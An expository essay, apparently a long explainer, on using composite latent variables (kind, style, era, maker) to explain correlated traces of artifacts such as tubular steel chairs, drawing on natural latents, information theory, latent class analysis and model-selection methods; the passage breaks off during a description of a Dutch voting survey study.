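# Composite latent variables for artifact categories: adding style, era and maker to kind

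## Why an artifact's traces stay correlated once its kind is known

A latent variable is an unobserved quantity used in a model to explain observed ones. Psychologists treat intelligence this way to explain why the same people do well on different tests. Kinds of artifacts, such as chair, lamp or violin, can play a similar role. Someone who learns that an object is a chair can predict a good deal about its outline, materials and museum catalogue entry. But the kind rarely explains everything that an object's traces, such as its photograph and catalogue entry, have in common, because objects of one kind also differ in style, period and manufacturer. Someone who already knows that an object is a chair can therefore usually learn more about its catalogue entry from a photograph of the chair. One proposed solution is a composite latent, which replaces the single variable "kind" with several variables,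 such as kind and style.

Tubular steel chairs are a clear case. Marcel Breuer, who ran the furniture workshop at the Bauhaus design school, designed one of the first in 1925, and Ludwig Mies van der Rohe's steel cantilever chair followed in 1927. According to the V&A's *Take a seat*, steel furniture then became so common that from the 1930s designers reacted against it by returning to plywood. So a curator who sees bent steel tube in a photograph of a chair can reasonably expect the catalogue to date it to around the 1930s. The Museum of Fine Arts, Houston's *Lounge Chair, Model no. B35 and Stool, Model no. B37* lists Breuer as designer, Gebrüder Thonet as manufacturer, c. 1930–1935 as the date and chrome-plated tubular steel as the first material. The Museum of Applied Arts in Budapest has another Breuer chair made by Thonet, in canvas and chromium-plated tubular steel, with a production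 date of 1930.

A date guessed from steel can be wrong. Mies's chair of 1927 is still in production, and the Museum of Fine Arts, Houston also has a piece in chrome-plated steel and leather that Mies designed in 1929–1930 and a factory made in about 1961–1966. Steel changes how likely each date is without settling it, which is enough to make the photograph and the catalogue entry statistically dependent even when we already know the object is a chair.

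### Entropy and mutual information

An artifact's traces, written X1, X2 and so on, are its outline, materials, catalogue text and record of use. A trace can be large (a whole photograph) or small (one line of a catalogue entry). A latent, written Λ, is an unobserved variable that a modeller introduces to explain the traces.

Two standard quantities from information theory make "explain" precise. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. The toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a choice among four equally likely options has 2 bits, and a certainty has 0. The conditional entropy H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, after someone sees X. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

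I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

The mutual information between X and Y measures how much seeing X reduces the uncertainty about Y. It is symmetric in X and Y, and it is zero exactly when they are independent.

As an invented example like the steel chairs, suppose a museum owns only chairs, half of them with steel frames, and that 80% of the steel chairs and 20% of the others date from the 1930s. Half of all the chairs then date from the 1930s, so before looking at a photograph, a visitor has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a chair does. Seeing the frame reduces this to about 0.72 bits, so the photograph and the date share about 0.28 bits of information. Since every object in the museum is a chair, knowing that an object is a chair doesn't account for this dependence.

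### Mediation, redundancy and natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) set out two conditions that a good latent should meet. They want to know when one agent's concepts can be expressed in terms of another's, whether the agents are people from different cultures or a person and an AI.

Mediation is the condition that the traces are independent of one another given the latent:

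P[X1, …, Xn | Λ] = P[X1 | Λ] × … × P[Xn | Λ]

A latent that meets this condition is a mediator. A textbook example is the bias of a die. Rolls are correlated while the bias is unknown, because a run of sixes makes another six more likely, but they are independent once the bias is known. When the condition holds only approximately, the mediation error measures the shortfall in bits. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the gap between two probability distributions, from the true distribution to one in which the traces are independent given the latent. With two traces it reduces to I(X1; X2 | Λ), the information they still share when Λ is known. In the museum of chairs, the mediation error of "chair" for frame and date is 0.28 bits.

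Redundancy is the condition that each trace alone determines the latent. There must be a function for every trace that gives the same answer:

Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2) = … = fn(Xn)

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets this condition a "redund". Their example is the colour of a bicycle in a photograph, which anyone can tell from any small patch of the bicycle's frame. The redundancy error for a trace Xi is H(Λ | Xi), the uncertainty about the latent that remains after seeing only that trace.

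A natural latent satisfies both conditions, exactly or approximately. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. You can measure the temperature from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and two chunks far enough apart are independent once the temperature is known.

Whether a latent passes the redundancy test depends on how the modeller divides the record into traces. A single roll of a die gives very little information about the die's bias, so the bias fails over single rolls. It passes over two batches of 500 rolls, since either batch gives nearly the same estimate. Similarly, the whole Houston entry makes it obvious that the object is a chair, but its materials line alone could almost belong to a lamp. The traces therefore have to be fairly rich, such as an entire photograph or catalogue entry, for kind to have a fair chance of passing.

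Kind fails on mediation, but it does well on redundancy with traces of that size. Either a photograph of a chair or its catalogue entry is enough to identify the object as a chair.

The two conditions are demanding together. If two traces have an exact natural latent, then f1(X1) = f2(X2) with certainty, and the traces must be independent once this shared value is fixed. Furniture traces do share a value, their kind, because a photograph of a chair never belongs with a catalogue entry for a lamp (clerical errors aside). But once the kind is fixed, steel still makes a 1930s date more likely without making it certain. Natural latents in real data are therefore usually approximate, and for many sets of traces none exists even approximately.

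### A mediator determines every redund

The main result about these conditions is that any mediator over a set of traces determines any redund over the same traces, even when two different people have chosen them for different purposes. If Λ is the mediator and Λ′ is the redund, anyone who knows the value of Λ can work out the value of Λ′.

*Natural Latents: The Math*, an earlier post on the discussion site LessWrong, compares the mediator to a pipe between X1 and X2, the only route by which information gets from one to the other. The redund is information that anyone can learn from either X1 or X2 alone. Since both ends have it, it must have gone through the pipe, so anyone who can see what is in the pipe can learn it too.

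The approximate version matters more in practice. Let ε_med be the mediation error of Λ, and let ε_red be the largest redundancy error of Λ′ for any single trace. Then

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2 ε_red

Wentworth and Lorell prove this with diagrams, but for two traces ordinary information theory gives it in two steps. First, take someone who knows Λ and is still unsure about Λ′. Showing that person X1 would bring the uncertainty down to H(Λ′ | X1) or less, so the rest must be information about Λ′ that X1 has and Λ lacks:

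H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(Λ′; X1 | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X1)

Second, X2 nearly determines Λ′ as well. So X1 cannot tell much more about Λ′ than it tells about X2:

I(Λ′; X1 | Λ) ≤ I(X1; X2 | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X2)

The first term on the right of the second line is the mediation error. When the lines are combined, the redundancy error appears twice, once for each trace. With three or more traces, the argument works for any two of them, so a modeller can use the pair that best reveals Λ′.

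Carol has a coin of unknown bias, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1000 times and notes the median, which for heads and tails is whichever came up more often, then repeats this with another 1000 flips. The bias is an exact mediator between the two batches. The median of the first batch is approximately a redund, since the second batch nearly always has the same median, and the two differ only when the coin is almost fair. Wentworth and Lorell calculate a redundancy error of about 0.058 bits, so the bound on Carol's uncertainty about the median, given the bias, is about 0.12 bits. Treating the two redundancy errors separately halves this bound, because the first batch determines its own median exactly and only the second batch contributes an error.

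The bound is informative only when it is small compared with the entropy of the redund. Whether an object is a chair or a lamp is at most 1 bit. If the redundancy error is half a bit for each trace, the bound is already at least 1 bit, so the theorem no longer rules anything out.

### Why the theorem matters for agreement

Two people can predict the same things equally well using quite different ideas. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made this problem famous by arguing that observation alone does not settle which internal structure a theory should have. Wentworth and Lorell give it a precise form with two modellers, Alice and Bob, who divide the record into the same traces and assign them the same probabilities. Each has some latent that explains all the dependence between the traces. Alice cannot see Bob's latent, and the question is whether she can be sure that it contains her own concept.

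If Alice's latent is natural, it is a redund. Bob's latent is a mediator, so the theorem guarantees that Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he has picked. If Bob's latent is also natural, it is a function of Alice's too, so the two are the same variable up to relabeling. Natural latents are unique in this sense. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only natural latents give Alice this guarantee.

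The guarantee is only that a translation exists, and Alice and Bob still have to find it. The error bound accounts only for imperfect mediation and imperfect redundancy, not for disagreement between Alice and Bob about the traces themselves. A curator and a furniture dealer, for example, may well disagree about how often steel chairs date from the 1930s.

This mathematics belongs to a larger conjecture, the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that many different minds will learn much the same high-level concepts because of how the world is structured. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, a review and critique of the research programme, count human-made things among the candidates, saying that cars are probably a natural abstraction in the same way that trees are. They add that philosophers dispute whether artifacts can be natural kinds, meaning categories that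 reflect real structure in the world, independent of human convention. That dispute matters less to the mathematics than it may seem, because a convention that thousands of factories and museums follow also affects the traces, and a modeller can test for mediation and redundancy without knowing where the pattern came from.

### Trivial mediators

Mediation alone is easy to achieve. If the two traces are a photograph, X1, and a catalogue entry, X2, then X1 is itself a mediator between them. Once the photograph is known, nothing about it is left to vary, so it cannot be correlated with the catalogue entry. X2 is a mediator for the same reason. With any number of traces, the full record is a mediator, and so is the full record minus any one trace.

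A low mediation error is weak evidence that a modeller has found a good latent, because a modeller can always achieve a low error by putting more of the record into the latent. Taken to the limit, this makes the latent a copy of the archive. For example, a complete photograph of a chair is not a concept, but its mediation error is exactly zero, which is lower than the error for "chair".

Trivial mediators are also why the definition has to include redundancy. Bob can use the photograph itself or the catalogue entry as the latent. If Alice wants her concept to be recoverable in both cases, it has to be readable from each of them alone.

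### The proposed repair and two doubts about it

If frame material and date stay correlated among chairs, the obvious fix is to include whatever links them in the latent variable. Chairs that share a style tend to share materials and dates, so the modeller replaces kind K with the pair (K, S), where S is style. If some dependence remains, the modeller can add era and maker too. With the right components, the traces become independent given the composite variable, or nearly so, and mediation holds again.

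The first doubt is whether a composite latent is unique. Only a natural latent is a function of every other mediator, and a composite latent may no longer be natural, because a trace that reveals an object's kind need not reveal its style or maker. In general, as a latent takes in more information, its mediation error falls and its redundancy errors rise. *Daniel C's Shortform* ties this trade-off to the latent's entropy. Without redundancy, two people can choose different latents that both achieve full mediation. One curator might account for the steel chairs' correlated traces with kind and style, and another with kind, manufacturer and decade, and neither could work out the other's latent from their own.

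The second doubt is about human-compatibility, meaning whether a latent found by another modeller, such as an AI, matches or can be translated into a concept that people use. A person who says "chair" does not mean "mid-century chair by Thonet". A commenter on *Natural Latents: The Math* makes this objection about the concept "human". People fall into many subgroups whose members resemble one another in extra ways, so knowing only that individuals are human leaves a lot of correlation between them. A latent could include enough detail about every subgroup to remove that correlation, but the commenter thinks the result would be ugly and no longer the concept anyone wanted.

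The objection is partly right. The composite latent is a different variable from the human concept, but that doesn't mean the human concept has been lost. "Chair" is a coarse-graining of the pair (chair, Art Deco) that merges all the styles of chair into one value, so anyone who has the pair can recover the kind by dropping the style. This is harder when the latent has no labels, because nobody knows which part of it is the kind.

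### The chair-and-lamp example

A small example makes it possible to calculate all of this exactly. An object has a kind K, which is chair or lamp, and a style S, which is Art Deco or mid-century. Each is a fair coin toss, and the two are independent. There are three traces. The photograph X1 and the catalogue entry X2 both show the kind and the style. The record of use X3, which might be a log of people sitting down or switching on a light, shows the kind only. In the exact version no trace is ever wrong, so there are four equally likely objects:

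| Object | Photograph X1 | Catalogue entry X2 | Record of use X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art Deco chair | chair, Art Deco | chair, Art Deco | chair |
| Mid-century chair | chair, mid-century | chair, mid-century | chair |
| Art Deco lamp | lamp, Art Deco | lamp, Art Deco | lamp |
| Mid-century lamp | lamp, mid-century | lamp, mid-century | lamp |

Kind is an exact redund, since every column determines it, but it is not a mediator. Knowing that an object is a chair leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about its style. The photograph shows the style, which then determines the rest of the catalogue entry, so I(X1; X2 | K) = 1 bit. The record of use adds no dependence because it is constant for a known kind. Given the pair (K, S), all three traces are fixed and the remaining dependence is 0 bits. This is consistent with the theorem, since kind is a redund, the pair is a mediator, and the pair determines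 the kind.

A reader of *Natural Latents: The Math* raised a very similar puzzle about three boxes of doughnuts. All three have the same ratio of big doughnuts to small ones, but only the first two share a ratio of vanilla to chocolate. The reader asked whether this extra link between two of the boxes means that the three have no natural latent. A second reader suggested dividing up the traces instead of changing the latent, so that size and flavour become separate variables and the search for a latent covers only the sizes. For furniture, that would mean ignoring every sign of style in the photograph and the catalogue entry. The second reader then saw a problem with this approach. Nearly everything shares a little information, so a method that may discard whatever prevents a latent will find an "abstraction" even in a random heap of car tyres, trees and hydrogen atoms. Enlarging the latent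 has a matching weakness, since the objects in any heap will be independent given a latent with enough components.

Real furniture data is much like the example, except that the traces are imperfect. Aggarwal, Valiyev and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Style Compatibility for Furniture*, collected 90,298 product images from Houzz.com, an interior design website, including 22,247 chairs and 32,403 lamps. Each image came with text that could include the manufacturer, the materials and one of 17 styles. Style showed up in material for some pieces, and in colour or the curve of the parts for others, which is how it links one trace with another. But photographs revealed style imperfectly, and the team's best classifier named the listed style 49% of the time. Inaccurate listings probably caused some of the misses, since the team had to plan for duplicate images with different style labels, and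 deleted both copies in such cases.

The noisy version of the example allows for such errors. The photograph and the catalogue entry still show the kind correctly, but each shows the wrong style 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. The record of use is unchanged. The 10% is a round number, not an estimate, because a success rate over 17 styles does not convert into an error rate over two. Independence is the more generous assumption, because a chair that falls between two styles could easily lead the cataloguer and the viewer of the photograph to the same wrong style. The two traces would then share an error that the true style does not explain.

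## Measuring the dependence that kind leaves and finding its source

Before adding anything to kind, a modeller needs to know which traces are still dependent given kind, and how strongly. The modeller fixes a list of traces, estimates the dependence between each pair among objects of one kind, and then checks which candidate component, once added, removes it. Statisticians have long done this in latent class analysis, which sorts people or things into unobserved groups, such as patients with and without a disease. They call traces that stay correlated within a group "locally dependent".

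### Fixing the list of traces

The modeller lists the traces first because dropping some later can make almost any latent look good. Each trace needs definite values, such as a frame material, a decade or the style a viewer reads from the photograph. Measurements such as seat height have to be divided into ranges, and *Estimating Conditional Mutual Information for Discrete-Continuous Mixtures using Multi-Dimensional Adaptive Histograms* (2021) describes a way to fit the ranges to the data.

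The candidate components should come from a source other than the traces being tested. If the style label comes from the catalogue entry, holding style fixed also holds part of the entry fixed, and the dependence will fall whether or not style explains it. The Houzz images have this problem because their style labels came with the listing text. An independent expert's attribution is safer. Recording who photographed and catalogued each object also helps, because shared staff can create dependence too.

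### Conditional mutual information

For two traces, the quantity to estimate is the conditional mutual information, which averages the information they share within each kind:

I(X1; X2 | K) = Σk P(k) I(X1; X2 | K = k) = H(X1 | K) − H(X1 | K, X2)

This is the mediation error of kind for that pair, and it is zero exactly when the two traces are independent given the kind. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (Xu, 2026), a paper on fairness in machine learning, proves that this error also limits other signs of dependence. If a bounded score is computed from each trace, and both scores average zero within every kind, then their typical covariance within a kind, relative to their largest possible values, is at most √(2I), where I is the error in nats (1 bit is about 0.69 nats). An error of 0.01 bits allows a covariance of up to 0.12 on this scale, so an error that looks negligible in bits may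 still come with a visible correlation.

In the noisy example, the photograph and the catalogue entry each show the right style 90% of the time. Among chairs, both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time, so they agree 82% of the time. Before seeing the photograph, a curator has 1 bit of uncertainty about the style in the catalogue entry. After seeing it, the curator can predict that style with 82% accuracy, which leaves 0.68 bits of uncertainty. The two traces therefore share 0.32 bits given K, compared with 1 bit in the exact version. When the style is also given, only the errors vary. These are independent, so the dependence falls to 0.

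Checking pairs can miss dependence among three or more traces. Suppose two traces are independent fair coin tosses and a third shows whether they match. Every pair is independent, but any two traces determine the third, so the mediation error of the whole set is 1 bit. Low dependence in every pair therefore doesn't quite prove mediation, though furniture records are unlikely to look like this example.

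### The bivariate residual

Latent class analysts usually work with counts. Let n_ab be the number of objects with value a in one trace and b in the other, and let m_ab be the number that the model predicts. The bivariate residual is

BVR = Σa Σb (n_ab − m_ab)² / m_ab

m_ab = N Σc P(c) P(X1 = a | c) P(X2 = b | c)

where N is the number of objects and c runs over the values of the latent. The product of the two probabilities is the assumption of independence.

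Take 500 chairs whose traces come out exactly in the proportions of the noisy example. The readings agree for 410 chairs, where independence predicts 250:

| Photograph | Catalogue entry | Observed | Predicted from kind | Predicted from kind and style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art Deco | Art Deco | 205 | 125 | 205 |
| Art Deco | Mid-century | 45 | 125 | 45 |
| Mid-century | Art Deco | 45 | 125 | 45 |
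| Mid-century | Mid-century | 205 | 125 | 205 |

Each prediction from kind is off by 80, so the residual is 4 × 80²/125 = 204.8. Adding style brings it to zero. The residual grows with the size of the collection. 5,000 chairs in the same proportions would give a residual of 2,048, while the conditional mutual information would still be 0.32 bits. The residual is therefore better for detecting dependence than for judging its size.

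The zero in this example is informative only because the style was identified without using the two traces. A modeller who estimates a two-valued style from two binary traces can always reproduce their table perfectly, so the test can't fail. Testing an estimated style takes more traces. Oberski and Vermunt (2018) calculated in *The Expected Parameter Change (EPC) for Local Dependence Assessment* that, with two latent classes, no leftover dependence between pairs can be identified from three binary traces, but four are enough to identify all six possible pairwise dependencies.

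### Testing for significance

When the model contains only an observed kind, the residual is an ordinary chi-square statistic. For a two-by-two table it exceeds 3.84 by chance only 5% of the time, so 204.8 is far too large to attribute to chance. When the modeller estimates a component such as style from the same traces, the residual no longer follows a chi-square distribution. Fitting pulls the predicted counts towards the observed ones, and the discrepancies in different cells depend on one another, but the residual does not correct for this. Some analysts still use 3.84 as a cut-off and others use 1, but according to van Kollenburg, Mulder and Vermunt (2015), in *Assessing model fit in latent class analysis when asymptotics do not hold*, either can be too strict or too lenient, depending on the data.

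A parametric bootstrap avoids this problem by simulation. The modeller fits the model to the real collection, then uses it to generate perhaps 1,000 artificial collections of the same size, in which the traces are independent given the latent by construction. The modeller then refits the model to each one and calculates its residual. The p-value is the share of these residuals that are at least as large as the real one. Refitting matters because it reproduces the distortion caused by the original fit. In simulations by van Kollenburg and colleagues, the method generally worked well, but its false alarm rate was inaccurate when a small sample was spread over a table with many cells.

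The score test is quicker because it needs only one fit. The model fixes ψ, the log-odds ratio between two traces within a class, at zero. The score test measures how steeply the likelihood of the data would rise if ψ moved away from zero, relative to how much that slope varies by chance. In large samples, the test statistic follows a chi-square distribution. Researchers also call it the modification index, and *AI Cartography* (2026) applies it to questions in AI benchmarks.

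The same calculation gives the expected parameter change, which estimates the value ψ would take if it were a free parameter. For the 500 chairs, the slope is the excess in one cell, 205 − 125 = 80, and its variance is 500/16 = 31.25. The test statistic is 80²/31.25 = 204.8, the same as the residual because this model has no estimated latent. The expected parameter change is 80/31.25 = 2.56, somewhat below the table's log-odds ratio of 3.03.

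The estimate is accurate for small dependencies but unreliable for large ones. Oberski and Vermunt simulated two classes and five binary traces, and in their less favourable setting the estimate was 0.054 for a true value of 0.05 but 2.19 for a true value of 0.5. A more robust version gave 0.69 for the larger value. Even a rough estimate of size is useful, though, because almost any dependence is statistically significant in a large enough archive, and small ones do little harm to the rest of the model.

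Twenty traces make 190 pairs, so a perfect model would still produce nine or ten false alarms per kind at the 5% level. *Beyond the number of classes* (Oberski, 2015), a study of how Dutch people report voting, adjusts for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one no greater than 0.05 × rank/m, and flags that pair and all those before it. This is meant to keep false alarms to about 5% of the flagged pairs. If only one of the 190 pairs were really dependent, it would need a p-value below about 0.00026 to be flagged, and 1,000 artificial collections are too few to measure a p-value that small.

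Refitting the model before acting on the whole list is useful because allowing for some pairs can change the results for others. Oberski and Vermunt tested for dependence among five dentists' readings of the same x-rays. Dentists 1 and 4 had a score statistic of 13.1, but after the model allowed for that pair and four others, the link between them was small and not significant. The score statistic for dentists 1 and 5 rose from 2.7 to 8.8.

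### Credit depends on the order of entry

Once the modeller knows which traces are dependent, they add candidate components one at a time and measure how much the dependence falls. When the components are correlated, the result depends on which one is added first.

Suppose each chair in the noisy example also has an era, early or late, which matches its style 90% of the time (early with Art Deco, late with mid-century). Era has no effect of its own on either trace. Adding it to kind still reduces the dependence from 0.32 to 0.09 bits, because someone who knows the era can usually guess the style:

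| Order of entry | Removed by the first component | Removed by the second component |
|---|---|---|
| Style, then era | 0.32 bits | 0 bits |
| Era, then style | 0.23 bits | 0.09 bits |

The chain rule for mutual information explains this. What style S and era E together reveal about a trace is a fixed amount, which splits in two ways:

I(X1; S, E | K) = I(X1; S | K) + I(X1; E | K, S) = I(X1; E | K) + I(X1; S | K, E)

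The component added first is credited with all the dependence that either could remove. It is fairer to report how much each component reduces the dependence when added first and when added last. Here era removes nothing when added last, so the modeller can leave it out. Real components may be harder to separate. Among violins, for instance, maker, city and year are strongly correlated, and each may remove a lot when added first and very little when added last. The data then give little reason to prefer one over another.

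### Dependence worth naming and nuisance dependence

A curator might want style, era and maker in the latent. Other sources of dependence are real but of no interest. A photographer may light every steel chair the same way and also write the captions, or a museum may copy a dealer's description along with its mistakes. Oberski separates substantive dependence, which belongs among the latents, from nuisance dependence, which a model should account for without treating it as part of the classification.

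Berzofsky and Biemer, in *Weak Identifiability in Latent Class Analysis*, list three causes of local dependence in surveys. Some questions measure a different latent variable from the rest, a mistake in one answer can carry over to the next, and some groups of respondents make more mistakes than others. In artifact records, the first would apply when the model leaves out style, the second when text is copied, and the third when a cataloguing department is careless.

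Copied text is especially hard to handle. Suppose that in half the records of the noisy example, the cataloguer copied the style that someone had read from the photograph. Kind alone would then leave 0.56 bits of dependence instead of 0.32, and adding style would leave 0.11 bits instead of 0. Era and maker can't remove the rest if the mistakes are unrelated to them. Adding a component for whether the cataloguer copied the style raises the dependence from 0.11 to 0.23 bits, because the two traces always match among the copied records. The modeller would do better to exclude the copies, or to count the photograph and its copied entry as one trace.

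There are several ways to look for nuisance dependence:

- **Use traces from different institutions.** Several museums may own the same model of chair, so the modeller can pair one museum's photograph with another's catalogue entry. Any dependence that remains is unlikely to come from shared staff, although it could still come from copied text.
- **Compare similar and dissimilar wording.** *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) tests for leftover dependence between grading criteria, and reports the results separately for the pairs with the most and least similar texts. The same split would help to expose copying between records.
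- **Test for shared groups.** Nagelkerke, Oberski and Vermunt (2017), in *Power and Type I Error of Local Fit Statistics*, study two residuals for people in observed groups. One compares each group's answers with the model's predictions, and the other measures whether members of a group resemble one another more than the model predicts. Both could be used for objects with the same cataloguer.
- **Look for blocks of traces.** Leftover dependence often runs through a whole set of related variables, such as every field that one cataloguer filled in. *Beyond Local Independence* (2026) learns these blocks from the data.

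None of these checks is enough to determine what is worth naming. Objects by the same maker would also produce a large group residual, for example. Even a perfect fit may not be enough, as Oberski and Vermunt found with a test for the US census. Respondents answered two questions about Hispanic ethnicity in one interview and two in another, and answers from the same interview stayed correlated. An earlier analysis had given each interview its own latent variable. Oberski and Vermunt used a single one for ethnicity and let answers from the same interview depend on each other directly. The two models predict identical frequencies, but one of the questions fails to identify Hispanic respondents 7.5% of the time in the earlier model and about 30% of the time in theirs.

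Whether to include the cataloguer in the latent variable therefore depends on what the model is for. A furniture historian would treat the cataloguer as a nuisance variable, while someone studying how museums describe their collections might include it.

### Small samples

Estimates of mutual information from small samples tend to be too high, because chance makes the counts uneven and this unevenness adds to the estimate. *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (Bâ, 2026) gives the average excess as about (r − 1)(s − 1)/(2n) nats, where r and s are the numbers of possible values of the two traces and n is the number of objects. The excess arises because an entropy estimated from a sample is too low by about (number of possible values − 1)/(2n). The two traces together have the most possible values, so their joint entropy is underestimated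 the most, and subtracting it makes the mutual information estimate too high.

A composite latent makes this much worse, since every combination of kind, style, era and maker is a cell with its own table. A cell with few objects has a large bias but a small weight in the average, and the two effects cancel. Each cell therefore adds about the same amount, whatever its size. With C cells, the average excess in bits is

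C(r − 1)(s − 1) / (2n ln 2)

which is the mean of an approximation that Goebel and colleagues published in 2005. It gives a threshold for testing independence, which Marx and Vreeken (2019), in *Testing Conditional Independence on Discrete Data using Stochastic Complexity*, compare with one of their own.

Ten kinds, six styles, five eras and four makers combine into 1,200 cells. With two binary traces and 10,000 objects, the estimated dependence averages about 0.087 bits even when the true value is zero. With kind alone there are only ten cells, and the overestimate is less than 0.001 bits. So if kind leaves 0.10 bits of dependence and the composite removes all of it, the estimate falls only from about 0.10 to 0.087, and the modeller may wrongly conclude that the composite hardly helped.

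The simplest correction is to subtract the expected excess. If some combinations of values never occur, *Ranking by Dependence* (2012) reduces the correction to match. Marx and Vreeken instead subtract a penalty based on the complexity of the distribution the data have to support. In their simulation with two binary traces, four cells and no true dependence, the plain estimate needed 684 samples to come reliably within 0.01 of zero, and theirs needed 72. For binary traces, they also cite a recommended minimum of ten objects per cell for the standard test of conditional independence. That would be 12,000 objects for the 1,200 cells, more than this archive has.

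Dividing the archive even more finely eventually has the opposite effect. If both traces are independent coin tosses and every cell contains two objects, the estimate averages 0.25 bits. With one object per cell, it is exactly zero because nothing within a cell can vary. A modeller who keeps adding components will therefore eventually reach a perfect score, even if none of them is related to the traces.

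## Choosing between more classes, a tuple, a hierarchy and direct links

A perfect score is always possible, even when cells don't run out of objects. *When Are Probabilistic Explanations Possible?* (Suppes and Zanotti, 1981) proves that if a set of two-valued variables has a joint distribution, they are all independent given some further variable. Traces recorded for the same objects always have a joint distribution, so the theorem covers any archive of yes-or-no traces. The proof constructs the further variable by assigning a different value to each of the 2ⁿ possible records of n traces, so 20 traces may need 1,048,576 values. This variable is a trivial mediator because it only repeats the full record, and Suppes and Zanotti themselves write that its "artificial character" severely limits its scientific interest.

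In every archive, some composite makes the traces independent, so a composite counts as a repair only if it is small and reportable. It should have far fewer values than there are possible records, and a curator should be able to write its value on an index card, in terms like "chair, Art Deco, 1930s, Thonet", without first looking up the traces it is supposed to explain.

### Four forms of repair

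A modeller can split kind into more classes, add variables that cross one another, nest finer variables inside coarser ones, or leave the latent unchanged and link two traces directly.

Splitting kind into more classes takes the least thought. The modeller fits a latent with, say, 12 values instead of 5, then looks at the results to see what the classes are. Since nobody has to name the classes in advance, this suits an archive that few people have studied. But the model cannot represent that two classes share a style. If Art Deco chairs and Art Deco lamps both tend to have chrome, the software has to estimate that tendency separately for each class.

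The number of classes is also hard to estimate when the traces are measurements such as height and weight. *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (Cai, Campbell and Broderick, 2020) studies models that assume a shape for each class, such as a bell curve, and estimate how many classes there are. If the assumed shape is even slightly wrong, the probability of any particular number of classes goes to zero as the data grow, because extra classes keep improving the approximation. Setting a maximum doesn't help much, since the estimate then typically settles at the maximum. Seat heights are unlikely to follow an exact bell curve within any style, so the estimated number of styles could rise just because the archive grew.

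Yes-or-no traces avoid the extreme form of this problem because 2ⁿ classes are always enough for n traces, but with 20 traces that limit is over a million. Miller and Harrison (2015), in *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components*, warn about the same sensitivity but still consider estimated classes useful for exploring complex data, which seems the right use for them here too.

A tuple such as (kind, style, era, maker) treats the components as separate variables, so any value of one can in principle occur with any value of another. This suits makers who work across kinds and eras. However, two modellers may choose different tuples that work equally well. The usual simplification is to include only main effects, so each component shifts the log-odds of a trace by the same amount whatever the other components are. For example, Art Deco would raise the log-odds of chrome equally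 for chairs and lamps. Where that is clearly wrong, the modeller can add an interaction between kind and style for chrome.

In a hierarchy, each value of a finer variable belongs to a single value of the coarser variable above it. The levels might be kind, tradition, maker and model, and pottery typologies often have a similar form. Nesting works best at the lowest level, because a model normally belongs to one maker. It works badly for makers, because a firm that produces both chairs and lamps appears in two branches as if it were two firms, and what the modeller learns about its chairs doesn't help with its lamps. Era doesn't fit neatly above model either, because Mies's 1927 chair is still in production.

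A direct link leaves the latent variable unchanged and lets two traces depend on each other within a class. In the notation of the score test, the modeller estimates ψ instead of fixing it at zero. This suits nuisance dependence, such as that between a dealer's description and a caption copied from it. The model now allows for the dependence between the traces given kind but does not reduce it, so kind is no better a mediator than before. To restore mediation, the modeller would also have to count the linked traces as one.

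Most archives probably need a mixture of these structures. Model could nest within maker, maker could cross with kind and era, and a few direct links could handle copied text.

### Counting parameters

The four forms differ enormously in cost. Take 5 kinds, 4 styles, 6 eras and 10 makers, which make 1,200 cells, and 20 binary traces. If every cell is an unrestricted class, the model needs a separate probability for each trace in each cell, plus 1,199 numbers for the sizes of the cells. With T classes and J traces, the total is

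T(J + 1) − 1 = 1,200 × 21 − 1 = 25,199

With main effects only, each trace needs a baseline and 4 + 3 + 5 + 9 = 21 effects, because each component needs one fewer effect than it has values. Twenty traces therefore need 20 × 22 = 440 parameters. If the four components were independent, the cell sizes would need another 21, for a total of 461. But style and era are correlated, and allowing an association between every pair of components adds another 155.

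| Model of 20 binary traces | Free parameters |
|---|---|
| Kind only (5 classes) | 104 |
| Kind with 10 direct links | 114 |
| Tuple with main effects, components associated in pairs | 616 |
| Tuple with main effects, any cell sizes | 1,639 |
| 1,200 unrestricted classes | 25,199 |

A hierarchy saves parameters by ruling out combinations. If each maker kept to one kind, one style and one era, only 10 of the 1,200 cells would contain anything, and even unrestricted classes would need just 209 parameters.

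The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, is a common way to weigh the fit of a model against its size. Mourad, Sinoquet and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey on Latent Tree Models and Applications*, write it as

BIC = log L − ½ d log N

where L is the highest likelihood that the model can give the data, d is the number of free parameters and N is the number of objects. Higher is better in this version. Many programs report −2 times this quantity, so that lower is better.

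With 10,000 objects, each parameter adds a penalty of about 6.6 bits. To offset this penalty, the 1,200 unrestricted classes would have to fit better than the 616-parameter tuple by more than 16 bits per object. The 20 binary traces have at most 20 bits of entropy in total, so hardly any archive of this size could justify the unrestricted version.

Crossed variables can need few parameters even when nobody has labelled them. Magidson and Vermunt (2001), in *Latent class factor and cluster models, bi-plots and tri-plots*, show that R independent two-valued latents need exactly as many parameters as R + 1 unrestricted classes. With 20 binary traces, four such latents define 16 cells using 104 parameters, the same number as 5 unrestricted classes, while 16 unrestricted classes would need 335. In the datasets they analysed, the crossed version typically fitted better and was easier to interpret.

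### Oberski's voting study

Oberski compared more classes with a tuple using panel survey answers from 9,510 Dutch residents who were eligible to vote. When asked in 2008, 2009 and 2010 whether they had voted in the parliamentary election of November 2006, 87%, 84% and 81% said yes. Official turnout was 80.4%. When asked in 2011 and 2012 about the election of June 2010, 87% and 84% said yes, while official turnout was 75.4%. Non-voters may have been less likely to take part in the survey, but the falling percentages for the same election suggest that some people also gave wrong answers.

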